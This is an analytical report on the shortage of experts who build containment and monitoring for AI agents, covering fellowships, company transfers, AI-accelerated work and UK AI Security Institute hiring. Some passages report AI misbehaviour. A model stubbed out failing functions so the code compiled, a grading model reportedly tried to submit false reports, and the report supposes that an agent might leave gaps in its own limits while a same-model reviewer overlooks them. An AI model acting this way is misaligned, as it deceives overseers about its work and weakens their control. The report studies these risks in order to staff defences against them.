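The model leaves out mentors who quit. If 5% leave each year, growth in the first row drops from 15% to about 12%. The model also assumes there is enough money and that graduates can find jobs, which the number of fellows in 2026 makes doubtful.

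The table also has a big omission in leaving out people who arrive already experienced. MATS went from 7 mentors to 100 in four years, much faster than any row of the table, because it recruited established researchers. A field with 100 mentors that trains 15 new ones in a year grows by 15%, but if 10 experienced people also join from elsewhere, it grows by 25%. In a field of 1,000 mentors, the same 10 people would add only one percentage point, so outside recruitment helps most while the field is small.

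Training mentors might also help. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, an account of a 2026 residency, reports that Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field and found that new managers typically got no training. Hajj has begun trial workshops for them. If the workshops turn competent researchers into good supervisors, they could raise *c* without recruiting anyone.

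### Whether programmes reject the people they need

Another explanation for the shortage is that enough capable people exist but the field is bad at choosing them. Żurek points out that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with job performance, and that staff with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. Several fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for.

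In three MATS cohorts, applicants' scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Mentors rated only the applicants who got in, so the test may still be useful for excluding weak programmers. But all the information in the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts, so mentors evidently learned a lot about their fellows that nobody could have predicted from the applications.

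Experienced judges also have trouble predicting which junior researchers will do well. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

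Vague job requirements make selection harder. Żurek found that many descriptions of hiring needs don't say what kind of "research" the employer wants. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's article, a manager from outside AI safety described a technical hiring round that failed because the panellists disagreed about what makes a strong candidate, a disagreement that didn't show in the combined score. The people who then had to agree on criteria found that discussion more useful than the scores.

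Employers and mentors reply that they can't risk choosing the wrong people. If a supervisor has time for two juniors and one does poorly, half of that year's supervision produces little. Kidd argues that accepting even slightly weaker fellows could waste the time of top mentors, who are volunteers and won't work with people they don't want.

This reply explains why each employer is cautious, but that caution may still be bad for the field. The employer suffers all the consequences of a bad hire. When it turns away someone who would have become a good mentor five years later, most of the loss falls on the organisations that person would have worked for or trained people for. So employers will probably reject more borderline candidates than is best for the field, even if each decision makes sense for the employer.

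But better selection alone would not create more places, because if there is supervision for 120 fellows, the total is 120 whoever is chosen. It would help by picking more people who go on to supervise. In the model, raising the share of remaining fellows who become mentors from 16% to 20% increases growth from 15% to about 18% at a three-year delay. That gain is worthwhile, but the objection explains only part of the shortage, and it is most convincing for the programmes that leave places empty.

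Programmes could learn more about applicants with few extra resources. Some of the employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four to five times as many people. Others wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of each fellow's judgement, speed and independence. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) proposes that programmes refer applicants they narrowly reject directly to other programmes, but says organisations probably don't trust one another enough. Talent Commons, a shared applicant database now in an early trial with MATS and others, would at least let organisations see one another's applicants.

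Thomas-Walters suggests collecting figures on how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, and why searches fail. Employers could also help settle the argument by sharing this information. Selection is a large part of the problem if good candidates regularly reach the final round and then get no offer, but if few get that far, the field does lack experienced people.

### Programmes for experienced engineers

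Most fellowships teach research, which suits testing monitors but does less for other parts of containment that depend on security experience. Żurek found very few programmes that develop people for AI security, although MATS now has a systems security track. Experienced security engineers mainly need to learn how AI agents behave.

M3 is aimed at such people. It began during the 2026 residency as a "mentorless matching platform for AI security" (*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*). By November, cleverhack listed it as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Working without mentors would avoid the field's main limit, if participants can manage on their own. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* instead puts experienced cybersecurity staff into small research teams with expert advisers. It lasts four months and is mostly remote, so participants don't have to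 move.

The Anthropic Residency takes professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers (senior engineers who lead technical work but may not manage people), and does not require a background in machine learning. Residents spend six weeks to six months on a research problem, with their own mentor and time for study, and are paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. MATS also runs a residency for more independent researchers. It lasts 6 to 24 months, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and has up to 30 places annually.

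A three-month Anthropic placement costs $87,500 to $125,000 in pay, about five or six times a MATS stipend. Whether that is expensive depends on how many participants become mentors. In the example above, 12% of all fellows eventually do, so the stipends come to $160,000 for each new mentor. The residency would match that if 55% to 78% of residents became mentors, depending on their pay. That seems ambitious but not absurd for people who have already led teams, and they might be ready in one year rather than three. Each resident still needs a mentor, though a six-week placement takes half as many weeks of a mentor's time as a typical fellowship.

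Pay is a bigger obstacle outside the AI companies. BlueDot Impact found that the safety organisations it spoke to had fewer than 50 staff and could not match large technology companies' salaries, so they looked for people with motives other than money. Experienced professionals also risk their reputation by changing fields, and few know anyone in the new one. In September 2026, two of the residents in Berkeley held a free three-day workshop to introduce these professionals to possible employers and to grants that could support them while they changed careers.

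There is no good evidence yet on how many senior entrants stay, because applications for the residency closed only on 22 November 2026. The closest figure is for Anthropic's ordinary fellowship, where more than 35% of past fellows joined the company full time to work on safety. That figure may not apply to established engineers, who have better jobs to go back to than most fellows do.

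## Frontier AI companies: moving engineers across and using AI for part of the work

Fellowships mostly prepare people for research. A company that sells AI models also needs engineers who can make a safeguard work inside a product with millions of users, and it usually looks for them among its own staff. It can also give part of the work to AI, and some people expect this to end the shortage of experts.

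### Research posts and production posts

MATS found in interviews with hiring managers and others that frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, treat safety research and production work as separate jobs. Researchers look for and test ways to make models safer. Production engineers build the ideas that work into the systems customers use.

Production work is hard because a safeguard that improves one thing can easily make others worse. A change that reduces harmful answers may also make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Containment has similar trade-offs. After a researcher shows in a test that a monitor can detect dangerous commands, a production engineer has to run it on every command without noticeably slowing users down, and keep false alarms rare enough that users don't switch it off. The engineer must also decide what the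 agent may do while the monitor is broken.

According to MATS, this work takes senior software engineering skill, which people usually develop over years in industry. Companies fill these posts largely with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems and standards. People from fellowships have a better chance at research posts, especially if they know how to evaluate language models.

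MATS also concluded that nobody can learn production work outside a frontier company. That may be true of changing the model itself, but it seems too strong for containment. An engineer at a bank or a cloud provider can learn to restrict an agent's permissions without seeing a model's internals. The interviews covered AI safety in general, and most of their findings about production concern how models behave rather than what agents can access.

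Transferring employees internally could add many people quickly. Olson counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies. If these companies moved 1% of their other employees into safety posts, they would gain about 106 people, increasing their safety staff by 28%. That is slightly more than the central estimate for a year's growth in technical AI safety staff. Many of the other employees are not engineers, but even if only a third are, 106 people would be 3% of those engineers.

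### What a transferred engineer knows and has to learn

The coding agent's approval rule works only if the design covers every way code can reach customers. An engineer who has worked on the release software for five years may remember an old maintenance script that bypasses the rule. A formal methods expert from outside could take months to find that script, or might never think to look for it.

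Engineers who move into containment work usually lack experience with agents. When a control blocks an agent's first route, the agent may try another, which ordinary software doesn't do. Someone who has built only ordinary software may therefore put a limit in the obvious place and assume it will hold. These engineers also have to learn how to measure a monitor's errors.

A keen engineer could probably learn to write and check a transition table in weeks, and to restrict permissions in months. The monitor is the hardest part, but a frontier company already employs people to evaluate models. It can put one of them on the same team as the release engineer, which most companies that only use agents cannot do.

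An engineer who transfers may have to delay a release that former colleagues have worked on for months, and may later want to go back to their team. Training doesn't fix this drawback. Someone from outside would probably find it easier to object.

### What the transfer costs the product team

Suppose a company wants one more containment engineer. Hiring a specialist from outside takes six months, and the specialist needs four more to learn the company's systems, so the safety team waits ten months for useful work. If an engineer moves from another team in the company instead, the wait is four months: one to hand over the old job and three to learn about agents.

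If the company takes three months to hire an ordinary software engineer to replace the one who transferred, and the new hire needs four more to become useful, the replacement is ready in month seven. By then the product team has been short of one engineer for six months, since month one. The company therefore loses ten months of an engineer's work either way, but after a transfer the product team loses six of them.

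The transfer still eases the shortage, because it replaces a vacancy for a rare specialist with one for an ordinary software engineer, and there are far more of those to recruit. An auditor or a small safety organisation can't do the same, because it has no large engineering staff to draw on.

Product managers have reason to resist losing good people, and the safety team needs permission to take them. MATS found that internal headcount rules stopped some large organisations from growing even though they clearly had the capacity. Executives could change such rules much faster than anyone can train a supervisor, so budgets may cause part of the shortage at these companies.

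AI could make it easier for companies to move engineers from product work to containment. If it enables each product engineer to do 25% more, then 16 engineers can do the work of 20, and the team can spare four. The company may instead prefer to keep all 20 and build more features.

### How much AI speeds up work at Anthropic

Some of the best evidence that AI could make up for missing experts comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

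The main published measurement comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

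A doubling in how fast models improve implies a much larger change in what each researcher gets done, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the speed-up, so better methods have to supply all of it. If methods were responsible for a share *f* of earlier progress, then doubling total progress requires methods to improve faster by a factor of:

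*1 + 1/f*

This is 3 if *f* is a half and 2.5 if *f* is two-thirds, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. If computing for experiments grows only as before, researchers have to get 4 to 9 times as much done to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times as much, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

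Anthropic may also have bought more computing for experiments, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this would reduce AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. The argument uses a model in which:

*progress in methods is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing<sup>0.45</sup>*

In this model, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power doubles too. Testing a monitor also takes computing power, so a containment team that gets AI assistants but no extra computing power may gain less than Anthropic's researchers did.

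The disagreement is about how much AI helped, and even in Tadepalli's version its role is large. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the result as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Close observers had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

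METR's result is about developing models, where a benchmark score soon shows whether an idea worked. Some containment work can be scored in the same way. For example, a designer can measure a monitor's errors on a fixed set of cases, let AI try hundreds of changes overnight, and keep the best. But no score shows whether the team has thought of every way code can reach customers. The result is therefore good evidence about tasks like improving a monitor, but weak evidence about tasks like finding those routes.

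### The part of the job that AI doesn't speed up

Faster coding raises output only up to a limit if other work holds it back, as Thomas Kwa of METR argues in an analysis that some colleagues dispute. If AI makes a share *s* of a job *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

*output compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)*

| Share of the job AI speeds up | Output if that share goes 10 times faster | Output if that share takes no time at all |
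|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |

An engineer who spends half the week writing code can therefore at most double the number of designs they complete, however good the AI becomes at coding. They might spend the other half finding out how the release system really works, agreeing with the product team on what needs approval, and deciding when to stop a release.

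Checking the AI's code also takes time. Suppose a design needs 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work. AI cuts the coding to two hours, but the engineer spends six hours checking the result. The design now takes 28 hours instead of 40, so output rises by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 if no checking were needed.

AI can help with more than coding. A model drafted Soteria's rules, which researchers then checked. AI can also do much of the routine reviewing. In the earlier staffing example, the second stage of Anthropic's monitor cut the number of reviewers from 101 to about five. AI can therefore greatly reduce the number of people who review alerts, but it probably has a much smaller effect on how many are needed to design the system.

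### What the software rewrites needed

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Translating its 535,496 lines of code took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the AI cost about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. On that estimate, the project took about a hundredth of the labour. Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, but the finished program is public and Anthropic's own coding agent now runs on it.

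GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks. Jovanović (2026) explains in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Stephen Toub led the project, while teammates reviewed the work and built the software connecting the new code to other products. GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović puts the cost of the AI at roughly $120,000.

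Both projects had an unusually clear target, because the new program had to do what the old one did. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and Sumner could run them unchanged on the new version. GitHub also relied on automated tests, and it moved the code across in 128 batches while continuing to release the product, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

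Writing the coding agent's controller is a similar task once someone has produced the transition table, because the table defines exactly what the controller should do. AI can probably write that controller today with little trouble. Producing the right table is different. No older version has the right answer, so for this part of containment the rewrites are evidence of little more than general coding ability.

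They also depended on an expert, Sumner, who had started Bun five years earlier and spent most of the 11 days watching the AI's output for problems. About two minutes into the first full run, copies of the model began interfering with one another's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, Sumner asked for code that would compile, meaning the computer could turn it into a working program, and the model replaced the functions causing errors with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions, but someone with less experience might have mistaken the disappearing errors for progress.

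This fits what employers told MATS, which is that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools because they recognise and correct badly designed code, whereas junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. If so, AI raises the output of senior engineers, who are already scarce, much more than that of beginners, who are plentiful.

The Bun project had a small containment problem of its own. Some of its tests used up the machine's memory or network connections, and Sumner found that asking the model to be careful was not enough. The project used the operating system to limit what each test could use, although the machine still crashed several times. This is the same sort of work as building a sandbox, and it required someone who knew that operating systems could set such limits.

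Neither project clearly freed engineers for other work. Sumner would never have spent three engineers' time on the translation, and would realistically have kept fixing bugs in the old version. The summary of *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) likewise describes a rewrite of this size as impractical before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other companies rewriting large products, including Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that AI has changed the economics of such projects.

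Cheaper containment could likewise lead companies to build proper limits for agents that they now run with hardly any. That would make those agents safer without reducing the number of experts the companies want.

### Checking safeguards that AI wrote

Sumner's rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. One that is particularly relevant to safeguards arose because the old code performed an action inside a check. The new language silently removes checks of that kind, along with the action, from the version released to users, so the program worked for the developers but failed in some cases for users. If the same mistake removed an approval check, the controller could pass every test and then let unapproved changes through in real use.

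METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the rate is surely out of date, but the result still shows that tests can miss a lot of what an experienced reviewer cares about.

Sumner also used AI to review the code. Sumner had noticed that the copy of the model that wrote a piece of code was biased towards getting it accepted, so two other copies reviewed each change. They received only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and instructions to assume it was wrong. They caught serious bugs in code that looked fine and compiled without errors.

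How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of flaws, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then:

*share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)*

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of flaws get past both, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. Two copies of one model share their training, so their mistakes are probably quite strongly correlated. A person or another company's model could therefore catch more of the flaws the first reviewer missed than a second copy would, even if it were no better on its own.

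Using AI to build safeguards raises a further worry that translating Bun does not. An agent that would behave differently without its limits may have a reason to leave a gap in them, and a reviewer based on the same model may have a reason to overlook the gap. Reviewers that share a motive can't be treated as independent, however many there are. Such behavior may be rare, but OpenAI has disclosed that a model it used for grading tried to submit false reports.

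People therefore have to check some of the work, and the size of the code determines whether they can. Jovanović says no one at GitHub read all 800,000 lines. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading them would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of work. The coding agent's transition table, by contrast, has 17 permitted moves, so an engineer can read it in a morning and a separate program can check every path through it.

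A company can make good use of AI by keeping the controller, the part that enforces the limits, very small. AI can then write the test cases, the log viewer and most of the connecting software, while people read every line of the controller. An experienced designer still has to decide which part must be small and make sure that nothing outside it can release code.

### When doubled output closes the gap

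Whether AI removes the shortage also depends on how quickly the work grows. In an invented example, companies run 2,000 agent systems, where a system is one kind of agent with its own permissions and uses. Each expert can look after 10 systems a year, so the companies need 200 experts but have only 100.

| | Agent systems | Systems per expert | Experts needed | Shortfall with 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
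| Before AI help | 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| Output per expert doubles | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Output and systems both double | 4,000 | 20 | 200 | 100 |
| Output doubles, systems triple | 6,000 | 20 | 300 | 200 |

Doubling each expert's output eliminates the shortfall of experts if nothing else changes. If the number of systems also doubles, the shortfall stays the same, and if that number triples, the shortfall doubles. With a fixed number of experts, the shortfall shrinks only when output per expert grows faster than the number of systems.

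Growth in the number of experts helps as well. The share of systems that experts can cover rises when:

*growth in experts × growth in output per expert > growth in systems*

Each term here is a multiple of the previous year's level. Suppose output per expert doubles once, raising coverage from 50% to 100%, and then stays the same. If the number of experts grows by 26% a year while the number of systems doubles every year, coverage falls to 63% after one year, returns to 50% after about 18 months, and reaches 40% after two years. To keep coverage from falling, AI would have to raise output per expert by about 59% every year.

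Design work grows more slowly than the number of agents. A company that runs 64 copies of one coding agent with the same permissions needs only one design. The copies take 64 times as many actions as a single agent and so produce more alerts, but AI can already handle most of those. New uses for agents create much more work for designers than extra copies do, because a payroll agent, for example, needs different limits from a coding agent.

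Faster progress in AI makes each expert more productive, but it also produces more capable agents, which companies will trust with more valuable tasks and which may find gaps in containment that older agents missed. Experts' knowledge also goes out of date sooner. If half of what someone knows about current agents goes out of date every six months instead of every year, 71% of the material taught three months ago is still current, rather than 84%.

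In the longer run, the supply of experts depends heavily on whether companies keep hiring and training junior staff. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI doubles the output of 100 experts, but 5% leave each year and no newcomers join. After ten years, the remaining 60 do the work that 120 would have done before. Four-fifths of the gain from AI is lost, even if the number of agents hasn't grown. Companies could replace those who leave by transferring more engineers from product teams, as long as those teams still hire and train junior engineers.

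## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring specialists into government

The British government decided in 2023 to test advanced AI models itself, but unlike an AI company, it had almost no engineers it could transfer to the work. Only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was a frontier AI researcher, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The government had launched this taskforce in June to build a research team. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Most of its experts had to come from outside the department, so the institute is a good test of how fast a public body can recruit them.

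### From one researcher to more than 100

The AI Security Institute had 14 researchers in autumn 2023, according to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament. In February 2024 the institute's chair counted 23 in a progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The technical team had more than 30 people in May, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. By the end of March 2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff, according to the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026).

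| Period | Technical staff | Added per month | Yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to February 2024 | 1 to 23 | 2.8 | about 11,000% |
| February to May 2024 | 23 to 30 | 2.0 | about 150% |
| May 2024 to March 2026 | 30 to 100 | 3.1 | about 90% |

The growth rate falls sharply from one row to the next, but the number of people added each month hardly changes. From February 2024 to March 2026, the technical team roughly doubled every year, compared with a central estimate of 26% annual growth for technical AI safety staff generally. Most of that difference is because the team started small. If the institute keeps adding 37 people a year, its growth will fall to 37% in the next year and 27% the year after.

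If hiring was steady after May 2024, the institute had about 53 technical staff by the end of that year, within Hogarth's target. The counts are not quite comparable, because the last two are minimums and the "technical researchers" of 2024 may be a narrower group than the "technical staff" of 2026. The AI Security Institute's *About* page still gave "100+" in November 2026, which doesn't show whether the team had grown since the spring.

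The number of other staff is much less certain. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a minister's February 2024 count of roughly 200 officials across the institute and the government's AI policy directorate, but that includes people working on regulation and international relations. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. That figure probably covers only the technical staff, since the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

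### Hiring without open competition

British civil servants normally get their jobs through what the rules call fair and open competition. For example, applicants for a job leading the analysis of AI risks, advertised on Jobsgopublic, wrote a statement of up to 500 words. Staff sifted the applications, sometimes twice. Those who got through had a 20-minute screening interview, a written exercise, a 50-minute interview about their past behavior and a final 30-minute interview for senior sign-off.

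The people the institute wanted were used to quicker hiring. In their field, an applicant normally starts work within a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service hiring, and the law lets it exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for help, arguing that its goal was urgent and that the skills could not be found elsewhere in government.

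For the most senior pay bands, a department usually needs the Commission's approval for each exemption. The Commission instead piloted "class approvals", each of which covered several appointments at the institute before the candidates were known. The approvals set limits on the type of role and the method of selection, and the institute had to report regularly on how it used them. The Commission later increased the department's allowance and extended the approach to other organisations. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, similarly writes in *Reflections on AISI* that officials tend to give a team more freedom when it uses the freedom it has to get results.

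The selection process still has about as many stages as the ordinary competition. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, applicants for technical posts submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews. The institute also continued to advertise posts. A 2024 advert from the AI Safety Institute lists the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)". The institute presumably saves time by making an offer as soon as it finds a good candidate, without comparing all applicants or waiting for a separate approval.

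The Commission doesn't say how much time this saved. The one-week figure is what candidates expected, and the institute may well take longer. An exemption from competition also doesn't reduce delays from notice periods, visas or security vetting. Some posts need no vetting, but the common levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten years.

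### Fifteen senior appointments

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 people at the institute for April to September 2025. Seven were software or research engineers or their managers, and four did or led research. The others were a head of testing, a chief information security officer, a technical programme manager and a technical engagement lead.

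Pay Band 2 is normally the grade of a director, who runs a large part of a department. Ordinary software engineers appear on the list because the Commission counts people by salary as well as by grade. The list also has 18 people from other programmes, all on loan from other employers. The institute was the only body on the list that used these approvals to hire people outright.

Fifteen appointments in six months equals 30 a year, while the whole technical team was growing by about 37 a year. The exemption was therefore a major route into the institute, even judging by a list that leaves out lower grades and people whose names the government withheld.

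All 15 appointments were for 24 months, so keeping people may soon matter as much as hiring them. A 100-person team would need 50 recruits a year to stay the same size if everyone left after two years, but only 25 if everyone stayed for a second two-year term.

### Lower pay and other attractions

In autumn 2023 the taskforce saw its hardest problem as persuading leading researchers to join government, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. AI companies had raised pay enormously and also offered prestige and the chance to learn.

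The New York Times reports that the institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). That maximum is between 39% and 56% of the rate Anthropic pays its residents. Many staff turned down offers worth millions of dollars, and some described their time in government as a "tour of duty". The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to staff pensions, which closes a little of the gap. This would be £42,000 on the full £145,000, but part of each technical salary is an allowance that doesn't count as base salary, so the actual contribution is smaller.

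This pay is high by civil service standards. A 2025 AI Security Institute advert placed a research post outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. The institute's *Director AISI* advert of June 2026 offered £100,000 to £162,500, so its best-paid engineers can earn almost as much as their director.

The institute seems to have enough money to pay its technical staff more. Its budget is £66 million a year. If all 100 technical staff earned £145,000, their salaries would come to £14.5 million, or 22% of the budget, and raising them by half would cost another £7.25 million. Explaining such salaries to the rest of the civil service would be harder than finding the money.

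The institute can offer specialists early access to models from several companies and direct influence on policy, which most employers can't. But companies provide that access voluntarily and could withdraw it. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The companies restored access after 17 days. A longer interruption would probably have damaged recruitment as well as testing.

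### People who left

There doesn't seem to be a published turnover rate, but some of the leaders' moves can be traced. David Krueger, an academic who helped set up the taskforce, returned to university work after about six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had announced as a research director in October 2023, had stepped back from that role by February. Nitarshan Rajkumar, originally the department's only AI researcher, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

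In February 2024 the institute had three research directors: Irving, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield. Only Summerfield still held the post in November 2026. The institute's first director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within the department in 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director (first reported in Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*), and Henry de Zoete had replaced him by November 2026. Turnover may be lower among engineers, whose departures rarely make the news.

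Irving left the institute to move back to California for family reasons. He and two colleagues from its alignment team then founded a non-profit with researchers from Timaeus, another safety organisation. Clark (2026) covered the launch in June in *Import AI 461*, when the non-profit was called Sequent. It is now called Resolution and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalent staff within two years. The institute took about two years to add its last 70 technical staff. Resolution's founders concede that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else, and they do not currently plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring.

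### The posts closest to containment

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's jobs board had eight listings, two of them close to containment work. One was for technical roles in "Next-generation Agentic Controls and Forensics", and the other was for a workstream lead in "Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations", within the alignment team. Four of the eight, including the one for controls and forensics, invited expressions of interest, which let an employer collect names before it has a definite vacancy. The number of listings is therefore a poor measure of how many people the institute was about to hire.

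Controls are an agent's limits and monitors, and forensics (reconstructing afterwards what it did) is work for incident responders. The institute usually selects for different skills. For the 2025 research post, it looked for skill in choosing research problems and writing code, and for knowledge of how companies build, train and evaluate frontier models. These criteria suit someone who tests a monitor, but they don't cover permissions, operating systems or safe shutdown. The institute would need other criteria to find someone who could build the rest of a containment design.

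The institute has so far mainly tested containment. Irving recalls that when its research on AI control began, no developer had such protections, so researchers had to simulate defences and attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind.

The institute also seems to have accepted early that few people are expert in both machine learning and a particular risk. A 2024 advert on the jobs site Jobijoba, apparently for one of its research posts, said such people would be rare and encouraged those with either kind of expertise to apply.

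Government demand for these skills may soon rise. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. The next day he read MPs two passages from the letter, both about risk rather than staffing, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham then proposed that independent experts verify how developers manage risks, possibly while based inside the companies. That could require finding experts for several companies at once, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri were already warning the institute not to overstretch its technical staff.

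### Two comparisons

The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, far less than the British institute's £66 million (about $89 million). At the institute's level of spending per technical employee, $10 million would support about 11 technical employees. The centre could have more if it borrows staff or spends less on computing, but it could hardly match the institute's team on that budget. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a study to recommend how much funding the centre should have.

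The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another new AI unit in DSIT, is a closer comparison. It builds AI tools for public services, and in September 2024 it had 43 full-time equivalents and was recruiting towards 70, according to Parallel Parliament's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 43 includes all its staff, and the engineers it needs are more common than safety researchers. Still, its growth suggests that a British department could hire a few dozen people fairly quickly, even for work that wasn't aimed at preventing an AI catastrophe.

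### Why hiring was fast

The hiring rules probably explain less of the institute's speed than the Commission's account suggests. The institute had grown from one researcher to 23 by early February 2024, and it approached the Commission only that year. Its net monthly growth was about the same before and after. The exemption may have prevented a slowdown, though, because a larger team loses more people and must hire more to keep growing by three a month.

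Low pay clearly made hiring harder, though the special allowance helped. The institute's mission presumably made up for much of the remaining gap, since people gave up a lot of money to join. But this works only if enough experts are willing to make that sacrifice, and nobody knows how many are. The institute needed about three more experts a month, and at that pace a government would take about 27 years to hire 1,000.

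### Moving experts and adding new ones

Irving moved from Google DeepMind to the institute and then to Resolution, but neither move increased the number of experts. Many of the institute's first recruits had also worked at DeepMind, Microsoft or AI safety non-profits.

Hogarth's main early measure of the team's success was its total years of frontier AI experience, which rose from over 50 in September 2023 to 168 in January 2024. This measure also favored experienced researchers hired from other employers over talented beginners, who added no years to the total.

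But hiring an existing expert can enlarge the pool indirectly, because it leaves a vacancy somewhere else. Suppose a vacancy has a chance *a* of going to someone newly able to do the work, a chance *b* of going to someone already in the pool, and a chance *e* of staying empty. If someone already in the pool takes it, that person's old post becomes the next vacancy, and so on until the chain ends. Adding up the chances at each step gives:

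*people added per new post = a + ab + ab² + … = a ÷ (1 − b)*

The average number of vacancies in the chain is 1 ÷ (1 − *b*). The table uses invented chances and assumes each vacancy lasts six months.

| Newly able person (*a*) | Already in the pool (*b*) | Stays empty (*e*) | People added per 100 new posts | Average length of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 60 | 1 year |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 20 | 1 year |
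| 15% | 75% | 10% | 60 | 2 years |

Whether government hiring increases the number of experts depends on which employer is left with a vacancy at the end of the chain of hires. A large AI company can retrain one of its own engineers to fill it, which adds an expert, but a small non-profit's vacancy is more likely to stay open. A hundred government posts could therefore add many experts or hardly any.

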